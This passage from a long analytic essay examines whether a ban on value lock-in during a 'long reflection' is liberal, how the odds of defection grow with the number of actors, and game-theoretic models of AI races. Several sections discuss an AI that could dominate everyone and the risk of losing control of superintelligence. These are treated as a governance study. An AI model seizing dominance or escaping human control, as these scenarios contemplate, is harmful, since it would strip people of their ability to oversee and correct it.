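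The right covers both replacing one's religion and retaining it. Someone who makes their own faith unshakeable exercises the freedom to retain it but destroys their freedom to replace it. The Covenant does not settle whether they may do this, because the article is about coercion by others. It is also unclear whether belief editing counts as adopting a belief, which no state may restrict, or as a medical procedure, which a state may regulate to protect health. The legal commentary *Part 1 Freedom of Religion or Belief, 1.2 Freedom from Coercion* cautions against treating the inner and outer freedoms as separate spheres. A state that allowed all beliefs but outlawed the ways of acquiring them would leave little of the right intact.

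Settling another star is plainly practice, so a state may limit it, but only for the listed reasons, which do not include national security. The enforcer would have to show that a launch endangered public safety or other people's fundamental rights, and that the ban was proportionate to the danger. It is doubtful that anyone has a fundamental right to an unclaimed star.

### Why liberals tolerate closed communities

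Liberal philosophers have given several reasons for leaving such communities alone. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered the Mormons, who had fled persecution and settled in a remote desert. He strongly disapproved of their polygamy, but could not see "on what principles but those of tyranny" outsiders could stop them from living under their own laws, as long as they committed no aggression against other nations and let anyone leave who wanted to. He accepted that outsiders could send missionaries. Mill wrongly thought the Mormons were the first to make the region habitable. Ute and Shoshone people already lived there, so his argument would fit an empty star system better than it fit Utah.

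John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that reasonable people living under free institutions will go on holding incompatible views about how to live, because the evidence is complex and their experiences differ. He thought only oppression could make them all share one doctrine. He therefore wanted the state to justify its basic rules by principles that citizens with different views could all reasonably accept. If he is right, the centuries of free debate in a long reflection might never produce agreement, and a ban that lasted until people agreed would then never end.

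Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), lets each community be as strict as its members like. Chandran Kukathas goes further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) and does not ask communities to value independent thought or treat their members equally. In his view, a community's authority depends on its members' willingness to stay, so the essential protection is the freedom to leave.

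### Goldstein and Salib's three readings

Goldstein and Salib call the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that it sounds liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. They consider three things it might be.

The long reflection might be a pause enforced by law. Liberal institutions produce economic growth, which transforms societies. At 3% a year, an economy would be more than 360 times as large after 200 years, so Goldstein and Salib argue that a 200-year reflection could prepare for the change only by first preventing it. Like Hanson's objection, this is stronger against a ban on change than against a ban on lock-in. But they also ask whether the pause would forbid space settlement, and it clearly would forbid settling other stars. They would prefer to divide space into medium-sized properties, even if these went to whoever arrived first, and let trade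 correct the distribution.

Alternatively, liberal societies may have been conducting a long reflection for centuries, since they revise their ideas of what is valuable through argument, elections and markets. If so, Goldstein and Salib wonder what new process the advocates are proposing. The advocates could answer that the ban is new, since free speech does not stop a company from launching probes while others are still debating.

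The remaining option is to give the task to a superintelligent AI, which might do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. If its conclusions differed greatly from what people believed, forcing society to obey them would be illiberal, and MacAskill has already rejected automatic obedience as reckless. The AI could instead argue its case in public like anyone else, though it might persuade hardly anybody. This liberal approach would still need something like the ban, because people would want time to consider the AI's arguments before anyone acted on them.

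Much of this dispute depends on how important moral progress is. Goldstein and Salib think that markets serve people's preferences even when people are selfish, so a liberal future could go well with its values locked in. They acknowledge that lock-in is more worrying if welfare consists of particular goods, such as friendship or pleasure, that people might stop wanting. Their own defence of democracy also gives a liberal reason to fear lock-in. They think democracy's ability to correct mistakes becomes more valuable as lock-in becomes easier. Losers accept an election because they expect another chance to win, but they would have no such chance after a launch that nobody can recall.

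### Harm to other people's options

Advocates of the ban can reply that the believers affect others, because nobody else can use a star they have taken. But Mill did not think every lost opportunity was a harm. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he observes that whoever wins a competitive examination benefits from other people's disappointment, and he thought society should interfere only if the winner used force, fraud or treachery. He also attacked a temperance campaigner who claimed that the trade in alcohol violated his right to "free moral and intellectual development". Mill thought such a right would give everyone a claim on everyone else's moral perfection. An enforcer who complained that closed minds impoverished the debate would be making the same argument as the campaigner.

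Nozick's theory of property leads to a similar conclusion. He let people claim unowned things only if this left others no worse off, so nobody could take the only waterhole in a desert. But on the version of this condition he preferred, losing the chance to claim something for oneself does not count as being worse off. A community could therefore take one of the galaxy's hundred billion or more stars. Taking so many that others had nowhere to go would be more like taking the waterhole.

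Mill opposed Sabbath laws in general, but he allowed the law to protect a shared day of rest. He accepted that workers might want one day off a week, and that some of them could ruin it for the others by working. If everybody worked on Sundays, they would soon be doing seven days' work for six days' pay. The law could therefore suspend most industry for a day, though it could not tell people how to spend their leisure. Groups that would rather wait, but feel forced to launch because others might, are in the same position as these workers. Mill's reasoning would support a general halt to interstellar launches for their sake, but not any control over private belief.

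### The freedom to give up freedom

Mill also thought that the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. People normally respect a person's choices partly because choosing something is evidence that it suits him. A slave cannot choose again, so his remaining a slave is no evidence that he is content. An unshakeable believer may be content, but his contentment is no evidence that the belief suits him, because the edit would keep him content whatever he learned.

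Some liberal thinkers applied similar reasoning to doctrine. In *Kant Challenges His Society to Embrace Reason*, an excerpt from his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Kant denied that a church council could bind itself by oath to an unalterable creed. He held that such a contract would be void even if the sovereign confirmed it, and that a man may put off his own enlightenment for a while but may never renounce it.

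Declaring a contract void is a much weaker measure than banning an act. If a monk breaks his vows, a state that won't enforce them only has to let him leave. But a conviction fixed by editing the brain would last without a court's help, so the state would have to stop adults from having the procedure. The comparison with slavery is also imperfect because a slave has to obey someone else, while the believer runs his own life by a conviction he chose, unless that conviction is obedience to a living teacher. Not all liberals accept Mill's premise either. Nozick thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery.

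Mill's discussion of poisons suggests a milder rule. He opposed requiring every buyer to get a doctor's certificate, but thought sellers might have to record the buyer's name and purpose, sometimes with a witness present. Similarly, people who wanted a permanent edit might have to wait a year and listen to a former believer first.

### Children and the right to an open future

Feinberg's right to an open future would not let parents edit a child's brain to make their faith permanent. Article 18 protects the child less, because the Committee says states may not restrict parents' freedom to ensure a religious education in line with their own convictions. An edit is arguably not education, though the Committee had no reason to consider the question in 1993.

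Liberals disagree about how open a childhood has to be. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, which narrowed the careers open to them. Rawls wanted children in strict sects to learn at least that leaving their religion is not a crime. Mill proposed compulsory public examinations. On religion and politics, these would test only whether children knew what various people believed and why, so the children of dissenters would still grow up as dissenters, but well-informed ones. He did not want the state to run most of the schools itself, because it would then mould everyone to suit whoever held power. An enforcer that ran every school to keep minds open would create the same danger.

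The right ends at adulthood, so it gives no reason to stop an adult believer from closing his own mind. It also may not cover copies of digital minds, which could begin life as adults with their convictions already fixed.

### A ban that ends

Advocates can add that the ban only requires people to wait. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe, while planners decided how much development the area could bear, did not automatically count as taking the owners' property. A five-year halt to interstellar launches looks similar, but a 300-year halt does not, because someone with fifty years to live would never be allowed to go.

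Keeping the delay short would not justify interfering with belief either, since Article 18 makes no exception for temporary measures. The parties may never agree about values, so the ban would be easier to defend if it expired on a fixed date and they had agreed beforehand how to divide territory if they still disagreed.

### A church that wants to settle Tau Ceti

Suppose 5,000 members of a church want to edit their brains so that nothing could ever shake their faith, and then settle near Tau Ceti, a star about 12 light years away. At a tenth of the speed of light, the voyage would take about 120 years. The table shows roughly what each principle would allow.

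| Step | Article 18 | Mill | Freedom to leave | Open future | Ban on defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults make their own faith unshakeable | Protects the faith, perhaps not the edit | Doubtful, because of the slavery argument | Allows it | Does not apply | Allows it |
| Parents teach the faith to their children | Protects it | Allows it alongside a general education | Allows it | Allows it if the children can question it later | Allows it |
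| Parents edit their children | Probably does not protect it | Would forbid it | Nozick would object, Kukathas might not | Forbids it | Allows it, with so few children |
| The church governs itself on Earth | Allows only necessary limits | Allows it if members can leave | Allows it | Depends on how it treats children | Allows it |
| The church settles Tau Ceti | Allows a ban if it is necessary | Allows it only if settlers can leave | Allows departure, but leaving later is almost impossible | Doubtful for anyone born there | Forbids it if the settlement could spread |

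The edit would not end anyone else's reflection, which would continue with only 5,000 fewer participants. If the church expelled members who refused the edit, freedom of association would protect the expulsion, since a group may choose its members. Whether the others had consented freely would depend on what they stood to lose by refusing. Kukathas would accept even heavy losses as long as nobody physically stopped them from leaving, while someone guided by the Committee's examples of coercion would ask whether they risked losing their work or medical care. The ban on defection does not protect the children, so any rule against editing them has to come from their own rights.

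Mill's conditions for tolerating the Mormons would not be met on the voyage. Unless people live much longer by then, everyone who arrives will have been born on the ship and will have agreed to nothing. A dissident at Tau Ceti who radioed Earth for help would wait 12 years for the message to arrive and 120 for a ship, then spend another 120 travelling back. Kukathas thought that real freedom to leave requires a wider society willing to take people in, and there would be none within reach. Life in space might also make dissent harder. Charles Cockell argues in *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* that settlers would depend on one another so heavily for survival that those in charge could have great control over them. In his *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny*, he adds that the distances would encourage isolation. He also expects the laws needed to protect freedom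 there to become a kind of despotism, so sending an enforcer along would not be a simple remedy.

The church might promise to keep to one star, leave its children unedited and carry a library of rival views. On Earth, inspectors could check that it kept these promises, so a total ban would be disproportionate. At Tau Ceti, nobody could enforce them. Earth would learn of a broken promise 12 years late, and a settlement able to survive alone could probably build more ships. This is the best argument that refusing the launch is necessary, and it would apply equally to 5,000 settlers who were open to changing their values.

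### Is the ban neutral?

Rawls distinguished between laws that aim to favour one way of life and laws that happen to help some ways of life more than others. He thought a just state could avoid the first kind but no state could avoid the second. A ban on launches might be neutral in its aim, since it forbids the same act to everyone, but its effects would be very uneven. People who value open inquiry would get the period of debate they wanted, while people whose religion commanded them to settle the stars would have to disobey that command.

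The usual justification for the ban, that nobody knows yet what is valuable, is not neutral either, because the church denies it. Appealing to human rights does not fully avoid this problem. *A Commentary on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* quotes the jurist Manfred Nowak, who thought the Covenant was based on the assumption that each person, as a rational being, is "master of his or her own destiny", whereas some believers think that God is the master of their destiny.

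Without a ban, territory would go to whoever was fastest and least hesitant, so having no ban would not be neutral. A better justification would rely on fear of this outcome. The church has reason to worry that a rival faith will launch first and take everything, so it can accept a general halt without admitting any doubt about its own doctrine. But this argument supports less than the advocates of the long reflection want. It justifies a ban on land grabs and attempts to dominate, but not on editing one's own beliefs. It would also stop applying once the parties had agreed on a secure division of territory, even if the moral debate was far from finished. And it would not persuade a group that expected to win the race.

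States often deal with such people by exempting them. The Committee derives a right to refuse military service from Article 18, and many countries give objectors other work. An army can manage without a few thousand soldiers, and the reflection could manage without a few thousand unshakeable believers. But it could not safely exempt a launch that might spread from star to star, so an enforcer would have to stop sincere believers as well as opportunists.

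## How many actors could defect, and how fast would that number grow?

An enforcer could watch one church with one ship, but probably not ten thousand of them. Suppose n actors are each able to end the reflection, and each does so in any given year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that they all hold back for T years is

(1 − p)^(nT)

The second and third columns of the table assume that p is 0.1%.

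| Actors able to defect | Chance of lasting a century | Time until failure is as likely as not | Yearly risk per actor that gives a 90% chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 693 years | 1 in 950 |
| 5 | 61% | 139 years | 1 in 4,700 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 14 years | 1 in 47,000 |
| 5,000 | Practically zero | 7 weeks | 1 in 4.7 million |

For fifty actors to have a 90% chance of going a thousand years without a defection, each actor's yearly chance of defecting, p, must be no more than about two in a million. At that rate, an actor would take nearly 500,000 years on average to defect, longer than our species has existed.

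Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long civilisations last once many individuals can destroy them. He put n at about two for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, and at about 180,000 for a hypothetical genetic technique that could end civilisation. The second figure is the number of people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of using the technique, civilisation would have about an even chance of ending within four years. Nobody knows of such a technique, and publishing five papers doesn't make someone able to carry it out, but n can clearly differ enormously between technologies.

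### Correlation and deterrence

Real actors are not independent, since they read the same news and face the same crises. If fifty actors always moved together, with a 0.1% chance each year that they all defected, the reflection would have a 90% chance of lasting a century, just as it would with one actor. A single defection would end the reflection, so others at the same time would hardly matter. Correlation is less reassuring when actors are reacting to one another's moves, because their fear of each other also raises p, the chance that each defects in a given year.

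Nobody knows the true value of p, and that uncertainty also affects the estimate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of the fifty actors would ever defect and a 50% chance that each has a 0.2% yearly risk of defecting. The average yearly risk per actor is still 0.1%, but the chance of a century without defection is about 50% instead of 0.7%.

For the same average risk, differences between the actors make a defection more likely. If 50 actors each have a 2% risk of defecting this year, there is a 36% chance that none of them will. If 49 would never defect and one certainly will, the average risk is still 2%, but there is no chance of getting through the year without a defection. As Sotos points out, a single determined actor is enough, however low the average.

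Deterrence lowers p. If n stays the same, halving p doubles the reflection's expected length. If n grows tenfold, p has to fall to a tenth of its value to keep the total risk the same. Some people also ignore threats. Suppose there are a thousand capable actors, and ten of them ignore every threat and each have a 1% chance of defecting per year. Even if deterrence worked perfectly on the other 990, the reflection would have a 63% chance of ending within a decade.

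### Honest mistakes

Someone who wants what is best for everyone can still end the reflection by misjudging what that is. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

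In their model, N actors each estimate the value of some act to the common good, and any of them can carry it out alone. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If an act is harmful, and each actor has a probability q of mistakenly thinking it beneficial, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor has a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one actor makes it is about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty. The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and is also the one most likely to have overestimated the benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the parallel case of auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

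This could happen even if every party to the reflection were sincere. If twenty governments agreed to wait until humanity understood enough about value, and each judged for itself when that time had come, the first to be satisfied would launch its settlers in the belief that it had kept the agreement, while the other nineteen were still unconvinced.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The actors can share their evidence, though they may still disagree afterwards. Each can also require a higher estimate of the act's value before going ahead, since its decision only matters if everyone else is less optimistic. In one version of the model, where acts are as likely to be good as bad, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1, which reduces the chance of a mistake from 50% to 9%. Voting works even better. With five actors, the chance that at least one would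 wrongly go ahead is 58%, but the chance that a majority would is only 3%.

None of these remedies needs an enforcer as long as everyone follows them, and people with a common aim have good reason to. But a government will defer to a vote it has lost only if it doubts its own judgement.

The same problem occurs in reverse when any one party can block a decision, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. If the reflection could end only by unanimous consent, the most pessimistic party would decide when, and it might never end, as Hanson fears. A majority vote reduces both kinds of error, though it protects less against a rash majority than the supermajority Ord suggests.

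*The Unilateralist's Curse* also concedes that history may not support its advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its objection on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that some rashness helped restore the balance. The objection seems weaker for the acts that a reflection would forbid, because later generations could often correct a dissident's mistake but nobody could recall a fleet of probes.

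### People whom nothing deters

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments would have punished its use severely, but he thinks people driven by a grievance, a delusion or curiosity would still have destroyed many cities. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

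His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

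Making people less destructive would help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be. Devastation might take ten thousand such people or only one. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across three to six factors of ten, halving the number available helps only when the number needed falls in the narrow range between the new total and the old one.

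Unlike people who want to destroy a city, people who want to lock in their values expect to gain something, so there may be far more of them, and some would respond to a better offer. Bostrom separately considers the case where a few powerful states have strong incentives to do something terrible, such as striking first in a nuclear war. In that case, changing the attitudes of even a few governments would help a great deal. Launching probes would start out as a problem of this kind and become more like the homemade bomb as launches got cheaper.

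### How falling costs widen the circle

Nobody can launch a self-replicating probe yet, but the energy needed for one launch gives a rough idea of who might eventually afford it. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, accelerating a 5-kilogram probe to 99% of light speed would take about $38 billion of electricity, even with no losses. Only governments and a few very large companies could pay that. At 10% of light speed, the bill would be about $31 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. The launcher and the replicator would cost much more at first, but the launcher could be reused, and the replicator would be cheap to copy once designed.

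Rockets are also getting cheaper, which makes it easier to set up industry in space. Sending a kilogram into low orbit now costs less than a tenth of what it did on the Space Shuttle. In an essay for Forethought on improving the future, MacAskill credits SpaceX's price cuts with reviving interest in space governance.

Most groups today could not design a replicator, but they might be able to have an AI system do it. The number of potential defectors would then depend on how quickly advanced AI spreads. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

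The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, an analysis from October 2026 puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, and one from September gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. But even a lag of eight months is very short compared with a reflection lasting decades. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so each release permanently increases the number of people with the model's capabilities.

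The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has also fallen. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on an index of general capability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than six months later by the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 148, and Moonshot used roughly an eleventh as much computing power to train it. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Later developers can also learn from earlier ones and avoid much of the work of discovery, which is a reason to expect more actors to become able to train such models.

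If digital minds existed, more actors could run large numbers of them than could launch probes. An actor would need only a copy of the software and enough machines. The owners of the largest data centres could do it first, followed by anyone able to rent comparable hardware. Editing one's own beliefs would require still less. Once the procedure was safe and cheap, billions of people might be able to have it, but very few of them would hold enough power to end anyone else's reflection. For this act, the n in the formula therefore counts only the powerful people who might do it.

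An AI that could dominate everyone else is an exception, because its power depends on being ahead of other systems. If a hundred groups had equally capable systems, none could use theirs to take over. As the technology spreads, the number of actors able to defect in this way may fall, even as the number able to defect in other ways rises.

Growth in n shortens a reflection. Sotos calculates that if a constant n would give an even chance of failure within 600 years, the time falls to about 190 years if n grows by 1% a year, and to less than nine years if n doubles every year. With n doubling every year, halving every actor's p would add only one year, because n would double during that year and cancel the improvement. Such growth could not continue for long, but it could easily outpace any effort to make people more patient.

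### What could keep the circle small

Chips and energy are the most obvious limits on how many actors could defect. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects chips to become the bottleneck in AI development, since chip factories and their equipment take a long time to build. Essential parts of the supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, so a few governments could restrict who gets the best hardware. Billions of digital minds might need more electricity than the world now generates, and nobody could draw that much power unnoticed. These limits restrain someone much less if they need only one copy of a powerful model, perhaps to design a probe.

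A leader might also pull away from everyone else. If AI progress became ten times faster while followers stayed four months behind, their lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate. If the leader's economy also outgrew the rest of the world's, the number of independent actors might fall to one. With p at 0.1%, a single actor has a 90% chance of waiting for a century, but a government with no rivals might have a very different p. Everyone else would depend on that government and its successors continuing to wait.

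An agreement could reduce n without any one actor dominating. Assadi notes that it is much easier to imagine nearly every country joining a world government than every country joining. If 190 of 200 capable countries joined and never defected, and each of the other ten had a 0.1% chance of defecting each year, the chance that none defected in a century would be only 37%.

Finally, detection may get easier as defection does. MacAskill thinks cyber espionage would make it very hard for a country to hide from its rivals that it is speeding up its AI development. He also expects new factories and power stations to be easier to regulate than software, because they are visible and slow to build. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck that sends video and sound to AI systems, which alert human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person each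 year, monitoring all of humanity would take less than 1% of world output. He describes it to show what protection against the worst technologies might require, and leaves aside most of the objections. He also suggests narrower controls, such as having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the equipment. Launch services and large-scale computing could work the same way, which would keep them widely available but hard to misuse.

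Detection would have to be extremely reliable once many actors were able to defect. If 5,000 actors each had a 0.1% chance of trying in any given year, they would make about 500 attempts in a century. To have a 90% chance of stopping every one, an enforcer could miss no more than about one attempt in 4,700.

The number of actors who could defect during a period of reflection, n, therefore depends on the act and the date. The entries below are rough guesses.

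| Act | Able to do it now | When it first becomes possible | After costs have fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching self-replicating probes | Nobody | A few governments and very large companies | Perhaps thousands of organisations |
| Deploying an AI that could dominate everyone | Probably nobody | One or two leading developers | Fewer, if rivals have similar systems |
| Running billions of copies of a mind | Nobody | Owners of the largest data centres | Anyone who can obtain enough chips and energy |
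| Permanently editing one's own beliefs | Nobody | Digital minds and a few patients | Most people, though few could affect everyone else |

An agreement on probes would be easiest to reach while only a handful of parties had to sign it. At that point, most of them probably wouldn't yet believe anyone could build a probe.

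## Is restraint a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

Even if only two governments could build probes and both had promised not to, each might break the promise if it could gain enough by moving alone. Suppose each can either wait for the reflection to finish or race to fix its own values first. Each gets 4 if both wait and 2 if both race, and a government that waits while the other races gets 0. The table shows one government's payoffs under two assumptions about what racing alone is worth.

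| | The other waits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 3 | 3 | 2 |

If the payoff for racing alone is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both waited. Trust doesn't help, because a government would still gain by racing even if it were certain the other would wait.

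If racing alone is worth 3, each government does best by matching what the other does. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but each may be tempted to run after a passing hare. If a government thinks the other will wait with probability p, it can expect 4p from waiting and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Waiting is better if p is more than two-thirds.

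More generally, if racing alone pays T, and T is between 2 and 4, waiting is better when

p > 2 ÷ (6 − T)

The required confidence is 80% when T is 3.5 and 95% when T is 3.9. Once T reaches 4, even a player who is certain has no reason to prefer waiting. An assurance game with T just below 4 is therefore almost as difficult as a prisoner's dilemma.

Restraint also becomes harder with more players. Suppose the players decide independently and any one of them can spoil the waiting period. With ten others, each must be about 96% likely to wait for the chance that all of them wait to reach two-thirds. With fifty others, each must be about 99.2% likely to wait.

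The economist Amartya Sen drew this distinction in 1967, using the example of saving for future generations. If each person would rather spend no matter what the others do, people will save only if they are forced to. But people who are willing to save as long as the others do only need assurance that the others will.

### What racing alone is worth

People who doubt their own values have less to gain from fixing them early. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to an actor, and that racing alone is worth 5 if their present values are right but only 1 if they are mistaken, because the mistake becomes permanent. Someone who is 90% sure of their values can expect 4.6 from racing alone, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who is 60% sure can expect only 3.4, so they would rather wait if the others do, which makes it an assurance game. The border is at 75%, so a zealot who has made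 himself certain always faces a prisoner's dilemma.

The temptation also depends on how value grows with resources. In his Forethought essay on improving the future, MacAskill suggests that the United States could promise to share power and benefits with China after developing superintelligence. He thinks this would be in America's interest, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Both options give the same amount of pie on average, so the comparison depends on how much the last 20% is worth.

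| How value grows with resources | Value of a certain 80% (whole pie = 1) | Chance of winning everything that would be equally good |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.8 | 80% |
| As the square root | 0.89 | 89% |
| Levels off at a tenth of the pie | 1 | 100% |

A ruler who wants comfort, safety and a long life could probably get these from a small fraction of the solar system, so gambling for the rest would be foolish. But someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may value every galaxy equally, and would then prefer an 81% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed 80% share. Altruists with unlimited aims may therefore be more tempted to race than selfish people. A risk of disaster would make them more cautious. If the race had a 10% chance of destroying everything, for example, an 80% chance of winning would fall to 72%.

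Impatience makes waiting less attractive. Suppose the points from racing arrive immediately, but the 4 points for joint waiting arrive only when the reflection ends. If the reflection lasts 29 years or more, a government that discounts the future by 1% a year values those 4 points at less than the 3 it could get by racing alone, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At 69 years, it values them at less than the 2 points from joint racing. It would then prefer a race to joint restraint, and the parties would have no common interest in waiting. Leaders may also have personal reasons for impatience. A comment on a 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, observes that for an individual, getting superintelligence soon could be the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely.

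Finally, racing alone is worth more if the first mover keeps a lasting advantage, as it might if star systems are easy to defend. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser 2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill argues that assuring everyone that lock-in is off the table would "remove the pressure to get there first". That would work in either game if lock-in really had become impossible, but a promise not to attempt it would help only in the assurance game.

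### Models of a race to build AI

In a race to build powerful AI, the winner might also destroy itself along with everyone else. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, made the first formal model of this danger. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between them. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

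1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. When μ and e are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

Players in this model cannot choose to wait, and for a player who hates a rival as much as the model allows, a disaster is no worse than losing to that rival. Later models let players wait and allow a disaster to be far worse than losing.

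Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, imagine two countries developing AGI either at an ordinary pace or faster with fewer precautions. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both also pay a cost c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first, while one that goes slowly against a faster rival has a smaller chance, x. They face a prisoner's dilemma if

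(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. The left side is then 24. If c is less than 24, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is more than 24, each prefers to go slowly as long as the other does. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate too, because it will bear c either way.

The forum post reaches a similar conclusion. It treats a world in which nobody builds superintelligence as worth 0, winning as worth W, and extinction as a loss of D. If the chance that the winner's AI kills everyone is above W ÷ (W + D), the race is an assurance game. This threshold is 10% if extinction is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. In this model, the threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

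Fear of losing still makes restraint harder, because each side needs to be more confident that the other will wait. Suppose winning is worth 1, extinction is worth −9, and the risk of extinction is 20%. If losing to the rival is worth −1, waiting is better for a side that is at least 44% confident that its rival will wait. If losing is worth −5, the required confidence rises to 71%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the usual assumptions behind the case for racing. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of the system would be disastrous, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government. A state that cares most about its survival should therefore race only if it expects others to. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both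 hold back and 1 if both race. If we read their table to fit their definition, a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above about 11%.

They also give a less hopeful example, in which the United States thinks building superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and the United States considers that as bad as loss of control even if China keeps control. A government concerned only with survival would build, and would wait only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not. So even if the race is a trust problem, we can say little about whether the players will hold back until we know how much trust they need.

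All these examples treat the rivals as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider what happens if one state is ahead. They assume that racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe C times as bad as winning is good. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 1.6 and an assurance game when C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced.

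Now suppose C is 2, and the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both paused to work on safety. The leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does. But the follower can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader pauses, and it considers this worth the danger. Assuring the follower that the leader will pause would not help, because the follower would race anyway. The follower would pause too if the loser could expect half as much as the winner, which supports MacAskill's idea of sharing the benefits.

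Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government considers catastrophe several times as bad as victory is good. Their preprint also models only a single decision by two states, and they expect more players to make restraint harder. Another RAND analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that accumulating risks, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

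These results apply only partly to a period of reflection. An AI catastrophe would kill the people who caused it, so fear for their own lives might restrain them. But space probes that worked as intended would impose most of the loss on others, so c is close to zero and restraint has to come from other sources, such as doubt about one's values or satisfaction with a smaller share.

### Can repeated play sustain restraint?

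MacAskill gives two reasons for pessimism about slowing a rapid acceleration in AI. Laws against improving software would be hard to enforce, and rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. But he thinks espionage would probably reveal it if either side sped up, so the rivals are really in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the game is played repeatedly and cooperation is much easier.

Suppose two governments play the version in which racing alone earns 5 points, and they play it every year. Each waits until the other races, then races forever. A government that breaks the truce gains one point that year, because it gets 5 instead of 4. In every later year it loses two, because it gets 2 instead of 4. If there is always more than a one-in-three chance of another year, a government that breaks the truce loses more than it gains on average. But if both know which year will be the last, they have no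 reason to wait in that year. Waiting the year before then can't preserve the truce, so they race that year too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so both race from the start.

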